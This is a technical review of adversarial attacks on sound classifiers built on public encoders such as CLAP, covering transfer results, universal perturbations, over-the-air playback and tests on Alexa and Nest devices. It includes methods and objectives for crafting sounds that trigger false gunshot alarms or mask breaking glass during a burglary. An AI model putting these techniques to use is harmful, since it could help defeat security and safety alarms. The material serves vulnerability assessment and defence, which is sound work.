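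−log [ exp(aᵢ · tᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(aᵢ · tⱼ / τ) ]

where the sum runs over all the descriptions in the batch and τ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. The loss is small when a recording's embedding is much closer to its own description than to the others. A second term does the same from the description's side.

Once the model is trained, a developer can classify sounds without an output layer by embedding phrases such as "the sound of a gunshot" and picking the one whose embedding is closest to the recording's. This is called zero-shot classification. The developer can also add an output layer and fine-tune.

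The encoder also comes with its own front end. LAION-CLAP takes 48 kHz audio and uses a window of 1,024 samples, a hop of 480 samples and 64 mel bands. Developers have good reason to keep these settings, because changing them would give the encoder spectrograms unlike those it was trained on. For example, *CLAPSep* (2024), a system that extracts a chosen sound from a mixture, fine-tunes part of a CLAP encoder but keeps CLAP's spectrogram format.

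### Why the attack can carry over

Write f for the encoder, and suppose the product adds a single linear output layer with one list of weights, w, for each label. The attacker alters a dog bark until its embedding lies within a distance d of the embedding of a real gunshot. The product gives the real gunshot a "gunshot" score that exceeds the score of some other label k by a margin m. It must then also score the altered bark higher for "gunshot" than for k if

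d < m / ‖w_gunshot − w_k‖

With a margin of 3 and a weight difference of length 4, any sound whose embedding lies within 0.75 of the gunshot's is also classified as a gunshot. The attacker can reduce this distance using only the public encoder, without knowing the output layer or its labels.

This guarantee requires a frozen encoder. Fine-tuning changes f somewhat, so the embeddings of two inputs that were close before may be further apart afterward.

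Researchers first found this weakness in image systems. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) attacked fourteen public image encoders, and the altered pictures also fooled classifiers built by adding a new linear layer to those encoders. The attacker knew neither the encoder's training data nor the classifier's task. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) attempts something harder, which is to force a chosen output even after fine-tuning. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026), which studies encoders for brain recordings, adds that many products may share one encoder and therefore the same weakness.

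### Two attacks on CLAP

Torp and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with sound. Their attacker suspects that a system depends on CLAP but doesn't know which version it uses, what task it performs or how its developers adapted it. The attacker crafts audio using four public CLAP checkpoints (saved sets of trained weights) and never queries the target. Two of the checkpoints come from Microsoft (2022 and 2023) and two from the LAION project.

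The perturbation attack pulls a recording's embedding towards the average embedding of the target label and pushes it away from the original one, weighting the pull and push 5 to 2. After each of 1,000 steps, it limits the change to any audio sample to 0.0025. The attack uses all four checkpoints at once and randomly switches off parts of each network as it runs, so the change depends less on the peculiarities of any one model. The average SNR was 32 dB on ESC-50, a collection of 50 kinds of everyday sound, and 28 dB on UrbanSound8K, which makes the perturbation about as loud as those in the 2020 attacks on VGG13.

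In the synthesis attack, ConceptAttack, the attacker fine-tunes a public audio generator, Stable Audio Open, on examples of the original sound, such as meows. The generator starts from noise and turns it into a meow in small steps. At each step, the attacker uses gradients from the four checkpoints to steer the result towards audio that CLAP would label "gunshot". The aim is for people to still hear a meow.

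Steering too hard would make the sound less like a meow, so the attacker generates ten candidates, discards any that fail a check by two other audio models, and keeps the one that fools CLAP most strongly.

### Results by distance from the attacked checkpoints

Torp and colleagues tested the audio on research systems whose encoders are related to CLAP in different ways. Audio Flamingo 1 answers questions about recordings and uses Microsoft's 2023 encoder with its weights frozen. Pengi, a similar system, fine-tunes an entire CLAP-type encoder. Audio Flamingo 2 uses AF-CLAP, which NVIDIA trained separately and which shares no weights with the four checkpoints. Each cell below gives the ESC-50 result, then the UrbanSound8K result.

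| Model | Relation to attacked checkpoints | Accuracy on clean recordings | Chosen label, perturbation | Chosen label, ConceptAttack | Chosen label, generated without steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft CLAP 2023 | Attacked directly | 93% / 83% | 91% / 82% | 92% / 89% | 0.2% / 4% |
| Audio Flamingo 1 | Same encoder, frozen | 63% / 57% | 27% / 29% | 45% / 36% | 0.8% / 8% |
| Pengi | CLAP-type encoder, fine-tuned | 76% / 63% | 14% / 20% | 32% / 28% | 1.2% / 4% |
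| Audio Flamingo 2 | Separately trained encoder | 49% / 40% | 3% / 13% | 8% / 31% | 1.6% / 6% |

Picking labels at random would produce the attacker's choice 2% of the time on ESC-50 and 10% on UrbanSound8K. The perturbation attack does only slightly better than chance on Audio Flamingo 2. ConceptAttack does better, particularly on UrbanSound8K, but the published rates there correspond to only 90 clips, so the true value of the reported 31% could be from about 22% to 41%.

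The attack success rate drops from 91% on Microsoft's encoder to 27% on Audio Flamingo 1, which is surprising because Audio Flamingo 1 uses the same encoder, frozen. An attack succeeds on CLAP as soon as the embedding is closer to the target label than to the others. That embedding may still be some distance from the embedding of a real gunshot, and the layers that Audio Flamingo 1 adds can have different decision boundaries.

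Two captioning systems with frozen CLAP encoders show how much those later layers matter. Torp and colleagues scored each caption's agreement with the one the attacker wanted, on recordings from AudioCaps, a captioned sound collection:

| System | Clean clip, true caption | Clean clip, attacker's caption | Perturbation, attacker's caption | ConceptAttack, attacker's caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
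| EnCLAP | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| ClapCap | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

The perturbation attack controls EnCLAP's captions almost as well as a real recording of the target sound would, but barely affects ClapCap's. A frozen public encoder is therefore a reason to suspect a weakness in a product, but an assessor still has to measure it.

#### The retrieval result

The study tested text-to-audio retrieval, in which a user types a description and the system ranks recordings by how well they match it. On AudioCaps, ConceptAttack got the attacker's audio into AF-CLAP's top ten for the chosen description 52.0% of the time, compared with 6.1% for the perturbation attack. In a collection of a thousand recordings, a random one would make the top ten 1% of the time.

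*Audio Flamingo 2* (Ghosh, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the correct recording makes AF-CLAP's top ten 84.0% of the time. ConceptAttack's 52.0% is the best of several results. The attack put the attacker's audio in first place only 10.8% of the time. On Clotho, another captioned collection, it put that audio in the top ten 8.9% of the time, compared with at most 0.5% for perturbation.

Ranking in the top ten could matter to someone searching an archive for gunfire. But an alarm usually responds to the highest-scoring label, so the classification rates of 8% and 31% better indicate the risk of a false alarm.

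#### How independent AF-CLAP is

AF-CLAP shares no weights with the attacked checkpoints, but they overlap in design and training data. Ghosh and colleagues used the same HTS-AT transformer design as LAION-CLAP and the same general method of matching recordings to captions. At least nine of their training collections also appear in the training data listed in *Natural Language Supervision for General-Purpose Audio Representations* (2023), which describes Microsoft's 2023 version. Two gunshot classifiers from different makers, trained on private recordings, might have much less in common.

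Research on speech recognition gives some idea of how much shared training data matters. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) altered speech to fool public models pretrained on unlabelled audio, keeping the signal-to-noise ratio at 30 dB, and then tested it on twelve other models.

| Target recogniser | Number of models | Attacker's words transcribed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on the same or similar data | 6 | 50–81% |
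| Pretrained on other data | 2 | 20–22% |
| No such pretraining | 4 | 6–8% |

The success rates are per word, not per sentence. None of the six models in the first row had the same weights as the models the attackers used. Similar pretraining was enough for much of the attack to transfer, which fits the idea that models trained on similar data learn similar functions.

### Is it really an attack?

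ConceptAttack's results are harder to interpret than those of the perturbation attack, because ConceptAttack replaces the original recording with a generated one. Torp and colleagues report that it flipped 69% of Audio Flamingo 2's correct answers on ESC-50. They counted only clips that the model labelled correctly when generated without steering. Those made up 18% of the total, or about 90 clips.

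When all 500 clips are counted, Audio Flamingo 2 failed to name the original sound in 92% of the steered clips, but it also failed in 82% of the unsteered ones. Most of the failures therefore came from the generator or from the model's difficulty with the task, and steering added ten percentage points. The model labelled 49% of clean ESC-50 clips correctly in this study, whereas Ghosh and colleagues, who made it, report 84%. Differences in prompting or in matching answers to labels could explain the gap, but either way the attack was tested on a model that was making unusually many errors.

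The comparison with unsteered audio supports the targeted results more strongly. Without steering, the generated clips almost never got the attacker's label, so poor audio quality alone can't explain why Audio Flamingo 1 output that label 45% of the time with steering.

A more serious doubt is whether a steered meow still sounds like a meow. Torp and colleagues ran no listening test. Instead, they passed a clip if either of the two other audio models assigned at least 90% confidence to the original sound. These models mislabel 10–11% of ordinary ESC-50 clips and about 15% of UrbanSound8K clips. For the captioned collections, a clip only needed an embedding close to the original's in one of the two models.

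A clip could pass that check and still contain something that people would hear as a gunshot. If so, a model that labelled it "gunshot" would hardly be wrong, and the high transfer to AF-CLAP would be unsurprising. Torp and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the generator can search a far larger range of sounds than a small change to one recording allows, but they say they have not tested it. Until people have listened to the clips, the ConceptAttack rates are best treated as upper estimates.

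### Does fine-tuning remove the weakness?

Fine-tuning the encoder on a maker's own recordings may not break the attack. Torp and colleagues fine-tuned LAION-CLAP on AudioCaps for 20 rounds, five times with different random seeds, and tested the same attack clips throughout. ConceptAttack's targeted success on ESC-50 fell only from 86.4% to 82.1%, and the perturbation attack also weakened only slightly.

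This test retrained the encoder only lightly, with a low learning rate and CLAP's original objective of matching sounds to captions. Wu and colleagues had already trained the encoder on AudioCaps, so it had little new to learn. Retraining the encoder to tell gunshots from fireworks on a company's own recordings could change it far more.

Pengi is a harder test because its developers fine-tuned the whole encoder for a new purpose. The perturbation attack still produced the chosen label 14% and 20% of the time on the two datasets. But Pengi started from its own CLAP-type model, so the drop from Microsoft CLAP's 91% and 82% could come from the fine-tuning, the different starting point, or both.

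Olivier and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with three speech recognisers built from the same pretrained encoder. The recognisers differed only in whether their developers had fine-tuned them on 1, 10 or 960 hours of transcribed speech. Audio crafted on one made the others output 43% to 81% of the attacker's characters, against nearly 100% on the model it was crafted on. Two unrelated sentences would agree on about 15% to 20% of their characters, so the differences in fine-tuning weakened the attack in every case but never stopped it.

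Ordinary fine-tuning is therefore not a reliable defence. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) proposes a modified procedure intended to remove inherited weaknesses, so a maker who says it fine-tuned the encoder should explain how.

### Compression and playback

Platforms often compress or resample uploads. Torp and colleagues converted their clips to 8 kHz and back, which removes everything above 4 kHz. ConceptAttack still made LAION-CLAP output the chosen label about 74% of the time, down from 86% on ESC-50 and 79% on UrbanSound8K. It also kept much of its effect after heavy MP3 compression, low-pass filtering and added white noise, while the perturbation attack weakened faster. But LAION-CLAP is one of the checkpoints they used to craft the audio. An attack that barely works on a less similar system may be less likely to survive the same processing.

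They also played the clips through one speaker of a $250 desktop pair, outdoors in Hollywood on a busy Friday evening and inside a parked car. They recorded the sound with a professional microphone and with an iPhone 16 Pro whose audio processing they had switched off. With the iPhone, ConceptAttack made Audio Flamingo 2 output the chosen label 18–19% of the time, compared with 1.25–11.8% for the perturbation attack.

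| Audio Flamingo 2 | ESC-50 | UrbanSound8K |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean digital recordings | 49% | 40% |
| Chosen label, if labels were random | 2% | 10% |
| Chosen label, generated without steering, digital | 1.6% | 6% |
| Chosen label, ConceptAttack, digital | 8% | 31% |
| Chosen label, ConceptAttack, played and recorded by iPhone | 18–19% | 18–19% |

On UrbanSound8K, playback cut the success rate by more than a third, to less than ten points above chance. On ESC-50, playback more than doubled the success rate, even though a cheap speaker and street noise should make a carefully steered sound less effective. Torp and colleagues don't explain the increase. The background noise may have pushed the model towards certain labels regardless of the attack. Playing the unsteered clips through the same speaker would test this, but they tested those clips only as digital files.

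The microphone was also just 18 inches (46 cm) from the speaker. An attacker could realistically get that close to a device on a shop wall, but not to a sensor on a roof.

### Who could use these attacks

Torp and colleagues did not attack any commercial product or make claims about one. They tested only systems related to CLAP, so the results don't show how products built on PANNs, the Audio Spectrogram Transformer or BEATs would fare.

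ConceptAttack replaces the whole recording with generated audio. That can't help someone who is about to fire a gun, because they can't replace the sound of the shot. They would need a perturbation that still worked when it mixed with that sound in the air.

An uploader who wants to post a video of a particular shooting gains nothing from a synthetic gunshot and would need to alter the real soundtrack, but one who needs just any gunshot in a clip could use a generated one.

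Generated audio is best suited to triggering false alarms. A hoaxer could leave a speaker playing what seems to be hammering or a barking dog, and if a fully automatic alarm then reported gunfire, nobody nearby would have reason to suspect the speaker. If a person reviewed the recording, the trick would probably fail, provided the clip really sounds harmless.

### How far this revises the 2020 finding

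Subramanian and colleagues concluded in 2020 that attacks hardly transfer between models with different front ends. The owner of a product that uses a public encoder can take little reassurance from this, because the attacker has the same front end.

The CLAP study also shows that a single altered recording can fool models with different front ends. *CLAP* (2022) describes Microsoft's first version, which takes 44.1 kHz audio, starts a new window every 7 milliseconds and ignores frequencies above 8 kHz. LAION-CLAP takes 48 kHz audio and starts a window every 10 milliseconds. The same perturbation made each of the four checkpoints output the chosen label 78% to 91% of the time. But the attackers had computed it on all four, and they might not have found one that worked on a front end they had never seen. The window spacing in the 2020 study also differed by more, at 16 and 4 milliseconds.

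On the separately trained encoder, the perturbation attack changed 18–19% of Audio Flamingo 2's correct labels, though some of those changes may be due to ordinary sensitivity to noise. That is higher than the 2020 rates of 4.5% and 8.9% but well below the 41–44% between VGG13 and its close relatives. The 2020 rates therefore still look like a reasonable rough guide for quiet changes and unrelated models. They are much too low for a product built on a public encoder, where an assessor should expect targeted attacks to succeed tens of percent of the time unless a test shows otherwise.

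### How to trace the encoder

The simplest way to find out is to ask the maker which checkpoint the product started from, and whether the developers froze or fine-tuned it. The answer should also cover any earlier models the checkpoint was built from. Microsoft's 2022 version of CLAP, for instance, started from CNN14, one of the PANNs, so a product built on CNN14 is related to CLAP even if its developers never used it.

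An assessor who has the model file can compare its weights with those of public encoders. A frozen encoder's weights are identical to those in the public file, and lightly fine-tuned weights are usually still very close. The dimensions are also clues. In LAION-CLAP, the PANN encoder outputs 2,048 numbers and the HTS-AT encoder 768, and the final embedding has 512. A front end with a 480-sample hop at 48 kHz and 64 mel bands would be another hint.

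If the maker won't say and the assessor can only submit inputs and read labels, a method from image recognition may help. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) starts with an ordinary picture and a list of candidate encoders. For each candidate, the method turns random noise into a picture that looks nothing like the original but has nearly the same embedding under that encoder. Both pictures are then submitted to the service, which should often give them the same label if it uses that encoder. Under any other encoder, the two embeddings are unlikely to match.

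The method sends the service only 50 crafted queries per candidate encoder, five for each of ten ordinary pictures. It identified the encoder in 16 of 18 image classifiers and gave no answer for the other two. When the correct encoder was not on the list of candidates, the method wrongly named another in one case out of six.

Before relying on the result, an assessor should look at the raw number of matches and repeat the test with new samples. Fu and colleagues name a candidate when its match rate stands out statistically from the rest. With six candidates, one match in 50 stands out exactly as much as 26 in 50 if the other five have none, and one of their 16 successes rested on a single match. Their classifiers had frozen encoders and worked on images, so an audio version would first need a trial on systems whose encoder the assessor already knows.

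### How to test for an inherited weakness

An assessor who suspects a particular encoder can craft perturbations on its public checkpoint and submit the perturbed audio to the product. To find out whether the product inherited the weakness from that encoder, they also need to run the same attack from an unrelated encoder at the same SNR, and to test plain noise. Suppose audio crafted on LAION-CLAP makes the product output the chosen label 30% of the time, compared with 4% for audio crafted on an unrelated encoder and 1% for noise. The product then very probably inherited the weakness from LAION-CLAP or a closely related encoder. If all three rates are similar, the suspected encoder is not the source of the weakness.

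Generated audio needs different controls. The assessor should submit unsteered clips from the same generator, and ask listeners who don't know the purpose of the test what they hear in the steered clips. Steered clips in which listeners hear the target sound should not count as successes.

Keeping the encoder's name secret gives a maker limited protection, because an attacker can craft one change to the audio using several public encoders at once. In Torp and colleagues' experiments, the attacker did not know which CLAP checkpoint a system used but still controlled EnCLAP's captions almost completely.

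## Test whether the attack survives the room, and compare it with plain noise

A clip that fools a classifier when submitted as a file may have no effect when a loudspeaker plays it across a room. Torp and colleagues found that their generated clips still had some effect outdoors, but the microphone was within arm's reach of the loudspeaker. Anyone assessing an installed alarm needs to know whether the attack works at realistic distances. They also need the same comparison with plain noise as in the transfer test, which many studies leave out.

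### Between the loudspeaker and the label

Suppose a burglar wants to hide the sound of breaking glass by playing a crafted sound nearby. Write x for the sound of the glass and δ for the crafted sound. In a digital attack, the classifier receives x + δ. In a room, it receives something closer to

g(h₁ ∗ x + h₂ ∗ δ_τ + n)

Here h₁ and h₂ are impulse responses, which describe how a single click at one spot in the room reaches the microphone as a series of echoes. Convolution (∗) applies those echoes to a whole sound. The crafted sound starts at an unknown time τ relative to the glass, n is whatever else the microphone picks up, and g is what the microphone and the device do to the signal.

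An echo that travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound arrives 10 milliseconds later, or 320 samples at 32 kHz. The glass and the loudspeaker are in different places, so their echoes differ. Whether two sound waves reinforce or cancel each other also depends on how far each has travelled. At 1,000 Hz, a difference of 17 centimetres is enough to turn cancellation into reinforcement, so a sound that cancels part of the glass's energy at one position may add to it at another.

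Small loudspeakers reproduce little bass, and microphones lose some high frequencies. The device may adjust the volume automatically, suppress steady noise or compress the audio before it reaches the classifier. It also cuts the incoming sound into clips at moments the attacker doesn't know.

Triggering a false alarm avoids some of these problems, because the attacker can play the original sound and the change together from one loudspeaker. They then share the same echoes and stay aligned. In a bypass, the change has to work on a real event whose sound comes from somewhere else.

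### Crafted clips after compression, noise and echo

In *Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, Subramanian, Benetos and Sandler (2019) took crafted clips from the 2019 study of five models and altered them in ways that playing a file and recording it on a phone might. The clips came from four white-box attacks, with average SNRs of 50 to 56 dB. The researchers did the same to clean clips as a baseline.

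| Processing | Crafted clips that kept the attack's label | Crafted clips with any wrong label | Clean clips whose label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3, 320 kbps | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| MP3, 128 kbps | 84% | 84% | 0.1% |
| MP3, 48 kbps | 45% | 50% | 6% |
| Resampled to 20 kHz and back | 48% | 55% | 8% |
| Resampled to 16 kHz and back | 42% | 52% | 14% |
| Resampled to 8 kHz and back | 28% | 58% | 45% |
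| White noise at 60 dB | 81% | 82% | 0.2% |
| White noise at 40 dB | 32% | 36% | 2% |
| White noise at 20 dB | 3% | 26% | 13% |
| Echo of a large hall | 4% | 33% | 17% |

Echo removed the attack's label from 96% of the crafted clips, so these attacks would be almost useless for triggering a particular alarm in that hall. They seem somewhat more useful for a bypass, where another wrong label may be enough, because a third of the crafted clips were still mislabelled. But echo alone made the models mislabel 17% of the clean clips, so the attack accounts for only about 16 percentage points. After resampling to 8 kHz, 58% of the crafted clips had a wrong label, but so did 45% of the clean ones.

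Most of the attacks survived noise at 60 dB, which is quieter than the crafted changes, but most failed with noise at 40 dB, which is louder. The 2020 attacks, at about 29 dB, are louder and might survive much more noise, but Subramanian and colleagues did not repeat these tests on them. The 2019 results therefore show that very quiet changes are fragile, but they do not show that a room defeats every attack.

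Resampling to 20 kHz, which discards everything above 10 kHz, restored the correct label on about 98% of the clips crafted to fool the raw-audio DenseNet. Those attacks evidently relied on frequencies above 10 kHz, which a device that samples at 16 kHz would never pass to its classifier.

Gunshots were an exception to the general recovery. On VGG13, neither the hall echo nor noise at 20 dB restored the correct label for any altered gunshot. There may have been only about a dozen such clips, and Subramanian and colleagues don't report how VGG13 labelled clean gunshots after the same processing. If echo alone makes the model mislabel gunshots, these errors don't show that the attack survived it. Either way, someone assessing a gunshot alarm can't rely on an average over 41 kinds of sound.

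### Optimising over many simulated rooms

An attacker can prepare for the room by simulating it while crafting the sound. Instead of looking for a change that works on one exact waveform, they look for one that works on average over many rooms and many samples of noise. They minimise

average over h and n of loss(h ∗ (x + δ) + n) + c · size of δ

where the loss is low when the model outputs the label the attacker wants. In each round, the attacker draws a few impulse responses and noise samples at random, computes the gradient for each, and adjusts δ in the direction that helps most on average.

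Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, built an attack on DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser, that worked when played through the air. An earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner had succeeded every time as a file but never through the air. To make their attack survive playback, Yakura and Sakuma generated it using 615 impulse responses recorded in real spaces, random noise, and a filter that kept the change within frequencies that ordinary equipment reproduces well. They hid three short phrases in two pieces of music. For each of the six combinations, they found a version that DeepSpeech transcribed as the chosen phrase in ten out of ten plays, both from a loudspeaker half a metre away and over FM radio.

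The added sound had to be loud for the attack to work when played over the air. The six versions had SNRs of 0.2 to 13.4 dB, so the added sound's amplitude ranged from nearly equal to the music's down to about a fifth of it. Without impulse responses to simulate rooms, the attack worked only when the added sound was louder than the music, at an SNR of about −4 dB. Including them reduced the added sound's amplitude to roughly a fifth or a sixth of that level. In a listening test, 32% to 56% of people noticed something abnormal, but nobody made out the hidden phrase.

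The perfect success rate overstates how well the attack works. For each combination, Yakura and Sakuma played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and reported the quietest one that always worked. They selected these versions in the same room and on the same model for which they reported success. An attacker who can't see the output of an installed alarm can't select versions this way, and could expect only the average version's success rate.

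The method is still in use. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes adversarial music made by overlaying random human speech at each step and sometimes adding the echo of a randomly chosen real room.

### Sounds computed before the event

Simulating rooms doesn't help an attacker who can't predict the sound. A burglar doesn't know exactly how a window will sound until it breaks. Even the fast generator of Bhattacharya and colleagues needs the whole clip first, and by the time the attacker has recorded the breaking glass, the alarm has recorded it too. *DUAP* (2026), a study of attacks on voice control, notes that the work needed to craft a change for each input limits real-time use.

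The alternative is a universal perturbation, a single fixed sound that fools the model when added to many different recordings. The attacker computes it in advance from a collection of examples by minimising

size of δ + c · average over many x of f(x + δ)

where f is the penalty from the Carlini–Wagner attack. For a bypass in a room, the sound must already be playing when the event occurs.

Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, tested this on street sounds from UrbanSound8K, attacking five networks that take raw waveforms. They computed each perturbation from 1,000 clips and tested it on 874 others. Their better method changed the label of 83% to 92% of the test clips and forced a chosen label on 85% to 97%. When the chosen label was "gunshot", it succeeded on roughly 90% or more of the clips on the four networks with detailed figures available.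 On one network, a perturbation computed from a single recording worked on about 60% to 70% of clips.

They also tried each perturbation on the other four networks. The table shows the better method's results, counting any wrong label as a success.

| Network used to craft the sound | Average SNR | Success on that network | Success on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENVnet-V2 | 19 dB | 83% | 39–50% |
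| 1D CNN Rand | 20 dB | 88% | 34–68% |
| 1D CNN Gamma | 21 dB | 86% | 30–70% |
| SincNet+VGG19 | 24 dB | 87% | 19–34% |
| SincNet | 30 dB | 92% | 10–19% |

The quietest perturbation was the most successful on its own network and the least successful on the others, which matches the earlier transfer experiments. However, Abdoli and colleagues did not test plain noise at the same levels. Subramanian and colleagues found that white noise at 20 dB changed the labels of 13% of clean clips, so ordinary noise, rather than the way the perturbations were crafted, could account for some of the transfer at 19 to 21 dB.

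For attacks that aim for a chosen label, 10% is a rough baseline. An attack that did nothing would average that score over the ten possible targets under the paper's formula, because every clip already has one of the ten labels. The method that worked best on its own network averaged about 13% on the others, barely above the baseline. The paper's other method averaged 27%, so its ability to push clips toward a chosen label did partly carry over to other networks.

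All these tests added the sound digitally, starting at the first sample of each clip. Abdoli and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations "do not perform well in the physical world", but give no figures. Listeners could hear the noise, though they still recognised the original sounds. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) describes the same difficulty in speech recognition, where a perturbation must be fairly large to work on many inputs and so adds audible noise.

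### Music that stopped Alexa from hearing its name

*Adversarial Music* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2019) combined the two approaches in an attack on Amazon's Alexa. It targeted the wake-word detector, the small model on the device that listens for the word "Alexa". The detector is a speech system, but its task resembles an alarm's because it listens continuously for one kind of sound and ignores the rest.

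The researchers had no access to Amazon's model, so they built a substitute from Amazon's published descriptions of the architecture and trained it on publicly available speech and on recordings of ten people saying "Alexa". They then composed guitar-like music, adjusting the pitch and volume of each note so that the substitute missed the word on average over many recordings and simulated rooms. Their formula passes the word and the music through the same simulated echoes, but in the physical test a person spoke from one place and a loudspeaker played the music from another.

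The music reduced the real device's F1 score from 92.5% to 11.0%, and the substitute's in the same room from 93.4% to 11.0%. The F1 score combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of real events the system detects. Recall is the clearest measure of a bypass, and on the real device it fell from 92% to 10%. The reported precision of 11% would mean about eight false detections for every correct one, yet Li and colleagues write that false detections were relatively uncommon.

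They also compared the crafted music with ordinary sounds at the same loudness and positions, a control that most of these studies lack. The totals below sum their results over nine arrangements of speaker and listener.

| Sound played while someone said "Alexa" | Alexa responded |
|---|---|
| Crafted music | 14 of 90 times |
| Random synthetic music | 89 of 90 times |
| Random single notes | 86 of 90 times |
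| Real guitar music | 89 of 90 times |

Noise alone can't explain a gap that large. The attack weakened when the researchers played the music more quietly, but even at the lowest level they tested, Alexa missed the word more often than it responded. The crafted music lost its effect when they left the simulated rooms out of the optimisation. It also had no effect when it started a second after the word, whereas music that was already playing almost always worked. An attacker who can keep the sound going therefore doesn't need exact timing to bypass detection.

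*Adversarial Music* is good evidence that a sound crafted on a substitute model can disable a commercial device through the air. But the attackers knew a lot about the target's architecture, and the wake word is a much more uniform sound than breaking glass. The result also dates from 2019, and Li and colleagues did not test the attack on later versions of Alexa.

### Recent tests

Newer experiments leave most of this problem open for sound event classifiers. Su and colleagues report only digital tests of their attack on sound event detection, with no playback in a room. Torp and colleagues played everyday sounds through the air, but they played each complete altered clip from one loudspeaker. That setup matches an attacker trying to trigger the classifier, but an assessor can learn little from it about attacks on a real sound from elsewhere in the room, such as a window breaking.

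Schwarzer and colleagues simulated room echoes in their attacks on speech denoisers. They also designed universal perturbations, for which they kept the room and background noise the same while the speech varied, and called this a best case for the attacker. A fixed alarm in a quiet shop might come closer to that case than a phone its owner carries around, because the room hardly changes from night to night.

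*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) offers a useful test design, although its attacks target networks that recognise people by their voices. The researchers combined three loudspeakers with three recording devices in a soundproof studio and kept the distance and angle fixed, which makes it easier to see how much the equipment matters. This design can't show how echo, traffic or a change of position affects an attack, so an assessor would need to follow it with tests in an ordinary room.

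### Plain noise and the Nest devices

The clearest published test with real events on a home product is dos Santos and Nilizadeh's study of Google's Nest Mini and Nest Hub, which at the time could detect breaking glass. They broke 48 bottles, cups and plates near the devices, either in quiet or while a loudspeaker played background noise or white noise, and used no crafted sound. They had also played 15 recordings of breaking glass.

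| Sound | Attempts | Detected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded glass breaks, quiet | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| Real glass breaks, quiet | 18 | 6 | 33% |
| Real glass breaks, background noise | 18 | 2 | 11% |
| Real glass breaks, white noise | 12 | 1 | 8% |

The study measures how well the devices cope with noise, whether it comes from an attacker or a passing lorry, because nobody had optimised the noise against any model. The researchers still call the noisy sounds adversarial examples.

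The devices missed two-thirds of the breaks even in quiet. Noise appears to make matters worse, but the numbers are small. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. For background noise, there were 36 breaks and eight detections in total. If noise made no difference, the probability that exactly six of the eight would fall among the 18 quiet breaks is

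C(18,6) · C(18,2) / C(36,8) = 9.4%

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Seven would fall there with probability 1.9%, and all eight with probability 0.1%, which brings the total to 11.4%. A gap of the same size in the opposite direction is equally likely, so the p-value is about 0.23. The same test gives about 0.19 for white noise. Researchers usually ask for a value below 0.05, and neither comparison comes close.

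With both kinds of noise pooled, the devices detected 3 of 30 breaks, against 6 of 18 without added noise (p ≈ 0.06). Loud noise very probably makes breaking glass harder to detect, but this experiment doesn't establish by how much. It also can't show which noise is worse, because the white noise was 5 dB louder. The researchers measured how far each noise rose above the level of the quiet room, but not how loud the breaking glass was, so the SNR at the devices is unknown. A tester would need roughly 60 breaks in each condition to have an 80% chance of confirming a fall in the detection rate from 33% to 11%.

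The difference between recordings and real glass is better supported. Chance would produce a gap as large as 0 of 15 for recordings against 6 of 18 for real glass only about 2% of the time. dos Santos and Nilizadeh conclude that the devices are calibrated to respond only to real sounds. The loudspeaker may also have failed to reproduce part of the sound that the model needs, such as the highest frequencies. A hoaxer who plays a recording might therefore fail, but 15 failed attempts are still consistent with a true success rate of up to 18%.

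The team's own glass-break classifier, a convolutional network, correctly labelled every phone recording they gave it from these sessions, but it only had to sort prepared clips into two groups of equal size. A home device listens all day and may need a much stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, so an assessor shouldn't use a laboratory classifier's accuracy to predict how an installed product will perform.

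### How many gunshots the noise hid

In a second set of experiments, dos Santos and Nilizadeh digitally added noise to the clips they used to test their own classifiers. They report in the abstract a "nearly 100% success rate" against the gunshot classifier with a white noise level of 0.05, but the detailed results don't support that figure.

The test set had 150 gunshots and 150 other sounds, and the researchers added noise only to the gunshots. At a noise level of 0.05, the classifier labeled 177 of the 300 sounds correctly, an accuracy of 0.59. It had been 99% accurate on clean audio, so about 150 of those correct answers must have been for the other sounds, which were still clean. That leaves about 27 detected gunshots, which means the noise hid about 82% of the 150. The published precision of 0.77 and F1 score of 0.50 fit this count if they are averages over the two labels.

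The same calculation gives approximate results for the other conditions:

| Noise added to the event | Gunshots missed | Glass breaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| White noise, level 0.0005 | 30% | 10% |
| White noise, level 0.005 | 68% | 4% |
| White noise, level 0.05 | 82% | 14% |
| White noise, level 0.1 | 84% | 38% |
| White noise, level 0.5 | 100% | 78% |
| Traffic and talking, 10 dB SNR | 16% | 58% |

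The gunshot classifier missed every shot only at a noise level of 0.5, which has ten times the amplitude. Even so, an 82% miss rate from plain noise would be a serious weakness in a real alarm.

A noise level of 0.05 is also louder than it may seem. The noise's typical amplitude is 5% of the recording's highest peak, but a gunshot's peak is very short. If the shot lasts 50 milliseconds at half the peak amplitude in an otherwise silent three-second clip, the SNR averaged over the clip is only about 2 dB. The noise also fills the silence around the shot, where the logarithm in many front ends exaggerates small amounts of energy.

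The training sounds may have made the classifier more fragile. Its examples of "not a gunshot" included fans, pumps and valves, which produce steady noise, so it may have learned to treat steady noise as a sign that a clip contains no gunshot. Those examples did not include traffic or talking, which hid far fewer shots. A tester could check this explanation by retraining the classifier without the machine sounds.

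### The study's two defences

The first defence was adversarial training, which here meant adding noisy examples to the training set. Accuracy on noisy gunshots rose from as low as 50% to between 98% and 100%. In the tests with background noise, accuracy was 100% for both gunshots and glass breaks, higher than on clean audio before adversarial training.

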